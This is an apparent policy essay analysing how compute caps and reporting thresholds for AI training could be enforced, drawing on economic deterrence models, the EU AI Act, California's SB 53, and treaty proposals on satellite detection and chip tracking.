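Bankruptcy limits how far a regulator can raise the fine to offset a higher detection cost. Wrongful penalties also limit it, because a large enough fine will drive honest developers out of the regulated market.

Let *q* be the chance that an honest developer is wrongly penalized. Only the difference between *p* and *q* deters cheating, so the fine has to satisfy

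gain from cheating/(*p* − *q*) < fine < value of staying/*q*.

Developers cheat below this range and leave above it. The value of staying is how much more an honest developer gains by operating under the cap, after compliance costs, than by moving abroad or closing down.

Now take the developer used earlier to illustrate Becker's rule, who gains 30 by cheating, and suppose that staying in the market is worth 20. If inspectors catch 40 percent of cheats and wrongly penalize a share *q* of 5 percent of honest developers, the fine must be between about 86 and 400 to deter cheating and keep honest developers in the market. A higher *q* raises the minimum fine and lowers the maximum. At 10 percent, the fine has to be between 100 and 200, and at 16 percent, no fine can achieve both aims.

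Worse detection of cheats can also close the window of workable fines. With *q* back at 5 percent, a regulator whose detection probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 needs a fine of at least 200. At 0.125 it needs 400, the most that honest developers will accept. The compute model's rule that a doubled fine offsets a doubled detection cost therefore works only until the fine reaches that maximum. After that, the regulator has to loosen the cap or pay for better detection.

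Tightening the cap also narrows the window, because it makes cheating more profitable and honest business less profitable. If a tighter cap raises the gain from cheating to 50 and cuts the value of staying to 10, the window shrinks from 86–400 to 143–200.

(This calculation assumes that developers weigh only average outcomes. A small company that one wrongful fine could destroy would probably leave well before the upper limit.)

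### What rival governments will pay for monitoring

Governments can also refuse to join. Gan models two countries that agree to pause AI development, either of which might secretly resume. Both pay for monitoring, and each will join only if the pause is worth more to it than what it pays for monitoring.

In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country catches it in time, the race resumes and it gets 1. A detection probability *p* therefore deters cheating if

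1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires a *p* of about 0.32. Deterrence here means only that cheating doesn't pay on average. A country that tried it anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

The follower in this example is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to detect a secret advance by the follower. Monitoring with a 0.32 probability of detecting one in that time costs each country 0.86. This is less than the 1.5 each gains from the pause, so both are willing to pay for it.

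Neither country would pay for near-certain detection, because under Gan's formula, finding 95 percent of secret advances within the 12 months would cost about 6.7, more than four times what either country gains. Both would accept monitoring only up to the level that finds about 49 percent. An agreement can therefore be rational for both governments and still leave a risk that most people would consider far too high.

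The pause gets harder to sustain over time. Both countries' computing capacity keeps growing while the research is frozen, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. After a 24-month pause, the follower needs 5.7 months to overtake the leader, and the monitoring required to deter it costs 1.8, which is more than the pause is worth.

| Monitoring cost | Last month in which both countries would still join |
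|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 |
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never |

The limit in Gan's model is a complete stop, so a higher detection cost cannot make it stricter or looser. Instead, it shortens the pause or prevents it from starting. Governments that would refuse a full pause might agree to a looser cap, because a country that is allowed to do some research gains less by cheating. But a looser cap would also be worth less to both governments, so it would justify less spending on monitoring.

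Slow reactions have a similar effect to expensive monitoring. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after finding a violation, the last workable month moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

Gan states that no evidence guides the main values in the game, so the months are invented, like the caps in the earlier tables. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although in Gan's own simulation the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after restarting on schedule. The outcome also depends on how dangerous a race would be. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than resume the race. Its threat to resume is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower.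 The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4.

### Monitoring that works only above a threshold

In the compute model, each extra unit of spending buys the same increase in detection. This is optimistic if developers respond to being caught by cheating in a new way. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a firm that can redesign its violation each time the regulator recognises it, so that someone has to detect the new version from scratch. For example, a developer caught splitting a training run over ten clusters might switch to fifty clusters under different company names.

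When fines are limited, the game has three possible outcomes: the firm complies, it does harm until the regulator first recognises the violation and then stops, or it keeps redesigning the violation indefinitely. Better monitoring can get a firm that would keep redesigning to stop once caught, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may find more violations and have more work to do without reducing the total harm. The threshold rises if the firm uses AI to make its redesigns cheaper.

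A rough way to add this to the compute model is to include a set-up cost that the regulator must pay before detection works. At a *k* of 12, the best cap was 5 and was worth 12.5. A set-up cost of 10 leaves the best cap at 5, because the regulator pays the same amount whatever the cap is. A set-up cost of 13 is more than the cap is worth, so it is best to have no cap. The worst choice is to spend 9, which is too little for detection to work, so it deters no one and leaves society worse off than spending nothing. A government that adopts a cap and funds a small inspectorate as a compromise could make this mistake.

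Jin and colleagues also find that the false positive rate can matter as much as the intensity of detection when people have to review what an automated system flags. Suppose a monitoring system scans 1,000 training jobs, 10 of them illegal. It flags 9 of the illegal jobs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 50 jobs. If the staff can review only 20 of those 59 flags, they will find about 3 violations. Improving the system so that it flags all 10 illegal jobs hardly changes that number. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 percent leaves about 19 flags, so the staff can review them all and find all 9 flagged violations. A regulator in this position should fund better precision or more reviewers before more scanning.

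### The number of rivals

The compute model also assumes that the harm is 6 per unit no matter who does the training or how many competitors they have. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) questions this assumption. In its model, firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins.

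When the same resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that when there are few rivals, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

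Limiting resources could therefore backfire in an industry with few serious competitors. If a compute cap led three leading developers to cut their safety research to protect their speed, it would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. With many competitors, the same cap could reduce the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can do safety work.

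It is unclear how far this applies to a compute cap. A cap restricts the size of a training run, whereas developers in the model can put their resources into either speed or safety. A developer that can't use its chips for a larger run might use them for safety research instead. A cap that exempted safety testing, or came with a requirement to do it, would be less likely to have the perverse effect.

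Past the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that because the catastrophe would hit every competitor, it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, so making it larger does not slow the race. A regulator should not expect developers to obey a cap merely because they believe in the danger. They may want a cap because it would also hold back their rivals, and still gain by breaking it.

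Monitoring also costs more when there are more developers. In the compute model with *k* and the fine both set to 12, enforcing the best cap of 5 costs 5 per developer, or 20 for four. If the number of developers doubles and the budget stays at 20, the detection probability for each falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and the lowest cap the regulator can enforce rises to 7.5. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors monitored. If monitoring eight developers cost no more than monitoring four, the regulator could leave the cap at 5.

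## Reporting thresholds in the EU and California

The European Union and California both impose legal duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute, but neither limits how large a training run can be. A developer who hides a run avoids only the cost and scrutiny of those duties, so a penalty too small to deter violations of a cap may still be large enough to make developers report.

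### The two laws

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other evidence, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer that stops just below the threshold may therefore still face the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

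*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model under Article 52(1). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

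These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce its risks, and impose fines. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest the Act comes to a cap, although it affects the model's sale and not its training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, still prefers to start with technical talks.

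California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher than the EU's. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not generally require developers to notify the state that a model has crossed the threshold. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

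### Why let developers report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add one option to Becker's model of crime: an offender can confess and pay a smaller penalty for certain. If confessing costs *r*, and an offender who stays silent pays *s* when caught, the offender confesses as long as

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the penalty for concealing a violation is 100 and the probability of detection is 0.2, offenders will accept a penalty of up to 20 to report themselves. If the penalty were 20 for both concealed and reported violations, the expected penalty for concealment would be only 4, and nobody would report. Reporting therefore works only if the law punishes concealed violations more heavily than reported ones and inspectors keep checking those who report nothing.

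Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections because inspectors can skip developers who have reported themselves. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers have crossed a threshold. Without self-reporting, inspectors must check 20 developers to have a 0.2 probability of detecting each one that crossed. If the 30 report themselves, inspectors need to check only a fifth of the other 70, or 14. Developers have no more reason to cross the threshold than before, because the average penalty for crossing it is still 20.

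Self-reporting also changes what the regulator should do when inspections become more expensive. The next table applies Kaplow and Shavell's formulas to invented numbers. An offence causes harm of 80, offenders' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the largest possible penalty is 100.

| Cost of an inspection | Best *p* without self-reporting | Best *p* with self-reporting | Best charge for those who report |
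|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 67 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 44 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.31 | 31 |

A regulator facing an inspection cost of 80 should give up enforcement if there is no self-reporting, but with self-reporting some enforcement is worthwhile however much inspections cost. All offenders report themselves, so inspectors check only people who have not offended. The charge for reporting has to fall along with *p*, or offenders will stop reporting. At a very low *p*, the charge is so small that it deters hardly anyone, which leaves few people to inspect.

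For an AI developer, the burden of reporting a training run comes mainly from the duties that follow. When detection is more expensive, a legislature therefore has reason to lighten those duties, which it can do without moving the threshold. A cap leaves less room to reduce the burden of reporting, because a developer who confessed to a forbidden run would presumably lose the model, and with it at least the model's value.

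Kaplow and Shavell add that the advantage depends on how the authority looks for violations and may disappear. For example, a satellite survey of data centres costs the same no matter how many of their owners have reported.

Heavier duties can backfire, as in Harford's model of polluters, where a firm chooses how much to emit and how much to report. The firm always pays a fine on the excess it reports. If inspectors catch it under-reporting, it also pays the fine on the excess it hid, plus a separate penalty for concealment. Suppose the firm from the pollution example with a θ of 1 faces a limit of 3, a detection probability of 0.5 and a concealment penalty of half the square of the hidden amount. At a fine of 2 per unit, the firm emits 8 and reports 6. At a fine of 3, it emits 7 and reports 4. The higher fine reduces pollution by 1 unit but increases the hidden amount from 2 units to 3.

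*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, sets the same maximum fine for breaching the Act's duties and for giving the Commission false or misleading information. A developer who reports a model and then neglects its duties risks the same maximum fine as one who hides the model. The Commission must consider the gravity of each infringement, so it can still make hiding a model the worse choice by fining it closer to the maximum.

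### What the penalties deter

The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, the maximum is €600 million. If the probability of detection is 0.1, the expected fine is €60 million, which deters concealment that would gain the developer less than that amount. At the same probability, one $1 million penalty under SB 53 deters concealment that would gain the developer less than $100,000.

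Better detection would not close this gap, because even if California caught every violation, one penalty would deter only gains below $1 million. The attorney general might be able to charge several violations at once, but at a *p* of 0.1, the expected penalty would reach $6 million only with 60 violations.

The EU figure is an upper estimate, because fines have to be proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. If the developer expected a fine of one-tenth the maximum, the expected penalty would fall to €6 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, so the expected penalty at a *p* of 0.1 is at most €1.5 million.

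Whether such fines deter a developer depends on what it would gain by not complying. If the duties cost the large developer €20 million, a *p* of just over 0.03 makes reporting worthwhile at the maximum fine. If the law instead banned a model worth €2 billion, the same fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. The EU therefore could not turn its threshold into an effective cap just by replacing the duty to notify with a duty to stop.

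Being caught also has consequences beyond the fine. Suppose losing the European market would cost the developer €3 billion, and the Commission would order a withdrawal in one in ten proved cases. At a *p* of 0.1, this adds €30 million to the expected penalty. A developer may also lose customers and staff, and can expect officials to check its later reports more closely. These consequences matter more in California, where the fine is so small. But a developer who expects an offence to lead only to more talks with the AI Office has less to fear.

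### Checking declared compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. The study examines how the Commission could verify what developers report, and treats false figures for declared runs and undeclared runs as separate problems.

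For declared runs, they recommend requiring two estimates. One multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the share of the rated speed that the chips achieved. The other starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text or other data that the model learns from. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent less than a more detailed calculation.

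Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. For the same model, one method might give 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other 0.75 × 10²⁵, which is below the EU threshold. Officials could add a third estimate based on the electricity used.

All these checks rely on figures supplied by the developer. Comparing the figures will catch careless mistakes, but a developer determined to cheat can falsify them all consistently. Cloud companies have their own records of which chips a customer rented and for how long, and these are independent unless the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. The records give only an upper bound on training compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. About 75 percent of data centres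 are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to obtain the records.

The count also depends on what the law includes. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count all the compute used on a project, including for discarded versions and the creation of training data, but not for work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly contributed to the finished model's parameters. They would generally leave out compute used to generate training data with another model, partly because it is hard to measure. A developer might generate ten answers, or a hundred, to get one usable example.

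Suppose a project uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the final model, 3 × 10²⁴ on discarded versions and 2 × 10²⁴ on generating data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the broad definition and 6 × 10²⁴ under the narrow one. The developer could stay below the EU threshold under the narrow definition without hiding any compute.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

To find undeclared runs, regulators first need to know who has enough chips to carry them out. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data.

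Such a map works better for a high threshold than a low one. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a rated speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Running at 40 percent of that speed, a cluster reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about a month. A cluster a tenth as large, which companies would not have to report, could still pass the EU threshold in about a month but would need more than nine months to pass California's.

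Officials can also check a developer's reported compute by testing the finished model. If the model performs much better than that compute would predict, they can ask why. The reason may be an undeclared run, but it may also be a better algorithm or better data. This check is little help with a model that a developer keeps for internal use, because officials may not be able to test it.

People with inside knowledge may be more useful. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. The channel doesn't cover the duty to notify, which is in Article 52, but a customer could still complain that a provider had neglected the duties that follow from it.

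*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* describes a method for spotting when developers who rent chips split up a training run to stay below a threshold. The method measures each computing job's total compute, its speed and the rate at which its machines exchange data. A job that is high on all three counts as training, and one that is high on any of them counts as possible training. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs and refers the customer for inspection if their combined compute or speed is too high.

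To make this work, the cloud company has to start checking jobs well below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶, the paper suggests starting at 10²⁴. The same ratio would mean starting at 10²³ for the EU's threshold, where there should be many more ordinary jobs to check. The paper accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs, and expects the number to be manageable because few companies can train such models. That expectation is less convincing for the EU's lower threshold. Jin and colleagues found that more alarms do not help much if nobody has time to review them.

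The argument is promising, but it still rests on assumptions. The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, that each knows who its customers are, and that they share information with each other or with a regulator, which they do only partly today. The paper does not test the method on real workloads, and the public datasets it mentions do not represent the training of the most advanced models. It also identifies a gap that could open if decentralised training comes to need almost no communication between sites.

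### How the threshold sets the workload

A lower threshold gives officials more models to assess. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to plan a budget around.

They give no matching forecast for 10²⁶, but their growth figures support a rough estimate. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold about every year and a half. If that pace holds across the industry, about as many models should exceed 10²⁶ in early 2027 as exceeded 10²⁵ in August 2025.

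Having more models above the threshold weakens deterrence as well as adding paperwork. Suppose the AI Office can check 20 models a year, chosen at random, and always finds a violation if there is one. With 25 models above the threshold, the probability of detection, *p*, is 0.8. With 2,007, it is about 0.01. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the expected penalty falls from €480 million to about €6 million, even though the law and the maximum fine are unchanged.

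Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The fishery models also support loosening a limit when enforcement is expensive, but Erben and colleagues are mainly concerned with the cost of assessing models that developers have declared, a cost that would remain even if every developer were honest.

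A shortage of inspectors alone may not be enough grounds for the Commission to follow this advice, because it is not a technological development. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments make this necessary, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples.

Raising the threshold would be fairly safe, because the Commission could still designate a model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP if it had other evidence of systemic risk. It could also lower the threshold again and apply the duties to existing models.

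## Four proposed caps and the training sites that can be found

Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties that go further than the European and Californian laws by forbidding training above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. Four of these proposals include a specific figure, and the loosest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the strictest, 10²⁴. A hidden data centre just small enough for satellites to miss could exceed the strictest cap in about three days, but would need almost eight years to exceed the loosest.

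### Why the caps differ

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose the cap of 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of postponing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work.

The main reason for such a low cap, as in MIRI's other paper on thresholds, is uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model would need. Scher and colleagues therefore looked at existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They expect a cap slightly below that to prevent dangerous models built with the algorithms of the time, and to leave some margin for better algorithms.

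By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would not try to withdraw these models, because many of them have been published for anyone to download. It would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. Countries have previously accepted limits below what they already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

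Developers would also need approval for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to reach 10²², so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident. Models of that size have seemed harmless so far. By monitoring runs in this range, the authorities would learn whether algorithms were improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research.

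The cap of 10²⁵ comes from the white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which mentions it as an example of a ceiling in regulatory proposals that would "trigger higher scrutiny". That sounds more like a reporting threshold than a ban. The white paper sets no lower tier, and its main argument, that regulators can measure compute before a model exists, would support many other figures equally well. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, nevertheless list 10²⁵ as the level above which the white paper would prohibit training. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so that reading may be the intended one.

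Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a cap that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and counts the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. The stated reason is short. No AI system had used that much when the essay appeared, and a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower number. Developers would have to report their compute from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards. (Koopmanschap and Barten describe this tier as licensing.)

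A cap above every existing model restricts developers little at first. The essay accepts that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. It proposes strict legal liability and safety regulation for that risk, with the cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies more on its cap.

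The fourth proposal, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has the same cap of 10²⁷ and requires licences from 10²⁵, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *Keep the Future Human* describes it as more centralised, because a single international body would carry out all the most advanced development.

### What satellites can see

The stated reasons for these caps have little to do with which violations inspectors could find. Koopmanschap and Barten instead start by examining how the chance of finding a hidden data centre falls as the site gets smaller. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.) Sites below 10 megawatts are much harder to detect.

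Large training sites are easier to find than small ones because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site has to get rid of as much heat as it draws in power, which takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. This equipment looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is all the space the chips need. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre a tenth as large can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one a hundredth as large has no distinctive exterior features.

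Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories, university campuses and cryptocurrency mines have loads like that too, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. A load of 100 kilowatts is typical of a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt floor rests on a single open-source study. Its automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sources that open research lacks. Scher and colleagues think that agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents,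 but are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The floor also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Concealment similarly made nuclear tests harder to detect.

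### The floor in FLOP

To compare the floor with the caps, suppose that a site has 10,000 chips with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They run at 40 percent of that speed for 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. The site then performs

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is 40 times the strictest cap, four times the middle one and one twenty-fifth of the loosest.

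| Proposal | Cap in FLOP | Chips needed to reach it in 10⁷ seconds | Time a site with 10,000 chips needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 250 | 3 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | 2,500 | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path*; Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | 250,000 | 7.9 years |

Other assumptions change these figures, though not always the conclusion. A secret project might run for a year, and Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the speed of an H100. Together, these assumptions raise the total to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still less than a third of the loosest cap. If satellites could instead find every site above 3.2 megawatts, the largest hidden site would reach only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four months, slightly more than the middle cap. Better evidence about how small a site satellites can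 find would therefore matter most for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under all of these assumptions, a hidden site can exceed the strictest cap but not the loosest.

A developer that successfully hid a large training site could exceed even the loosest cap. With 100,000 chips, the site could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

*A Narrow Path* might also limit such a site's speed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it bans processing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the combined rated speed of 10,000 H100s. If that ban covers training clusters, any cluster large enough for satellites to find reliably would be illegal unless it was slower than its size suggests. The largest legal cluster would need almost eight years to reach the 10²⁷ cap, so the speed limit would be the stricter rule in practice.

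Scher and colleagues do not intend to rely on searching for sites from outside. If that were regulators' only method, the floor would count against the two lower caps, except as a safety margin at declared sites.

### Counting chips

Their alternative is to prevent anyone from assembling a hidden cluster. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered site. This is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used for AI, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

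After that, the treaty would treat chips rather like nuclear material. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar plan, in which each chip gets a cryptographic identifier at the factory and a central database records its owners, transfers and declared use. The system would flag a chip that was registered to one laboratory but started reporting from another region.

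Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so clusters small enough to stay undeclared should be too slow to matter much.

Registration also makes violations easier to prove. If inspectors find 300 chips in an undeclared building, they don't have to show what the chips were training, because the undeclared cluster is itself a violation of the treaty. A total ban on nuclear tests has the same advantage.

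Detectability influenced this rule more than it influenced the training cap. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, but think it might have to fall to 8 anyway.

The tracking system's one large gap is the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, although a search that included smaller sites would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

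A million chips in one place would be easy to detect because they would draw about a gigawatt. But a strict cap is hard to enforce because a developer could break it with far fewer. By the figures in the table, passing 10²⁴ FLOP in four months would take one in every 80,000 of the world's chips, passing 10²⁵ would take one in 8,000, and passing 10²⁷ would take one in 80.

Even an inventory that finds 99 percent of all chips would miss about 200,000. A single developer with all of the missing chips at one site could not reach 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, but the same chips would be enough for 800 separate violations of the 10²⁴ cap. Counting chips can therefore replace searching for sites under either cap, but the count has to be a thousand times more accurate under the 10²⁴ cap.

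Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, in reply to people who think old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon outnumber them. To find the old chips, governments would search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and send in the police where they suspected smuggling. They would also make owners report their chips. Scher and colleagues think large sites would take days or weeks to locate.

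Those methods work on private companies, but they are much less useful if the government itself is hiding the chips, because it would be investigating violations that benefit it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is cheating. Their treaty therefore protects whistleblowers and lets countries demand inspections of suspicious sites and use their own spies and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the two countries would check each other, which may be the hardest part.

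The problem should shrink over time if the factories are under control. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock that nobody can replenish will wear out or become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that if tracking succeeds, detection would be needed only when the treaty begins. A cap of 10²⁴ would then be hardest to enforce in its first few years.

One response is to phase the rules in. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could declare sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those of more than 10,000 within the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. The delay would give intelligence agencies more time to prepare, but also give governments more time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues compare this approach to the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

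The cap could start near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and come down as the inventory improved, much as the Office of Technology Assessment recommended for limits on nuclear test yields. But if models become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could legally train them until the cap fell below that level.

Training spread over many small sites would weaken all of these proposals, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on it.

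### Checking what registered chips do

A registered chip can still take part in a forbidden run, so inspectors have to know what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in eight proposals, including the four with caps. Two of the others, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and a 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues, are mainly about verification. Both combine several layers:

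- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the site.
- Instruments measure the chips' power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one.
- Hardware on the chips records or restricts their activity.
- Inspectors run declared jobs again to check that the operator described them truthfully.
- Surprise inspections and whistleblowers help to uncover sites that nobody declared.

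Using several layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss half of all violations, together they miss one in eight. But the first four checks all depend on knowing where the chips are, so they all miss an unregistered site, and adding cameras and instruments at registered sites doesn't help. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. In their tables, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Keep the Future Human* have no measures for finding hidden sites, although the white paper does mention satellite and energy monitoring in passing.

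Scher and colleagues propose a very intrusive system. Before a run of more than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. Military sites might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although other countries could see that as unfair. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

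Some of this has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras around the world. But neither has to inspect the most valuable trade secrets of competing companies.

Keep the Future Human describes a much lighter system. Checking compliance would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate, and chips would report how much they were used without revealing data or models. The essay argues that current chips already have the security features needed for a first version. A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to a signed message, because signals cannot travel faster than light. If the reply arrived within a thousandth of a second, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

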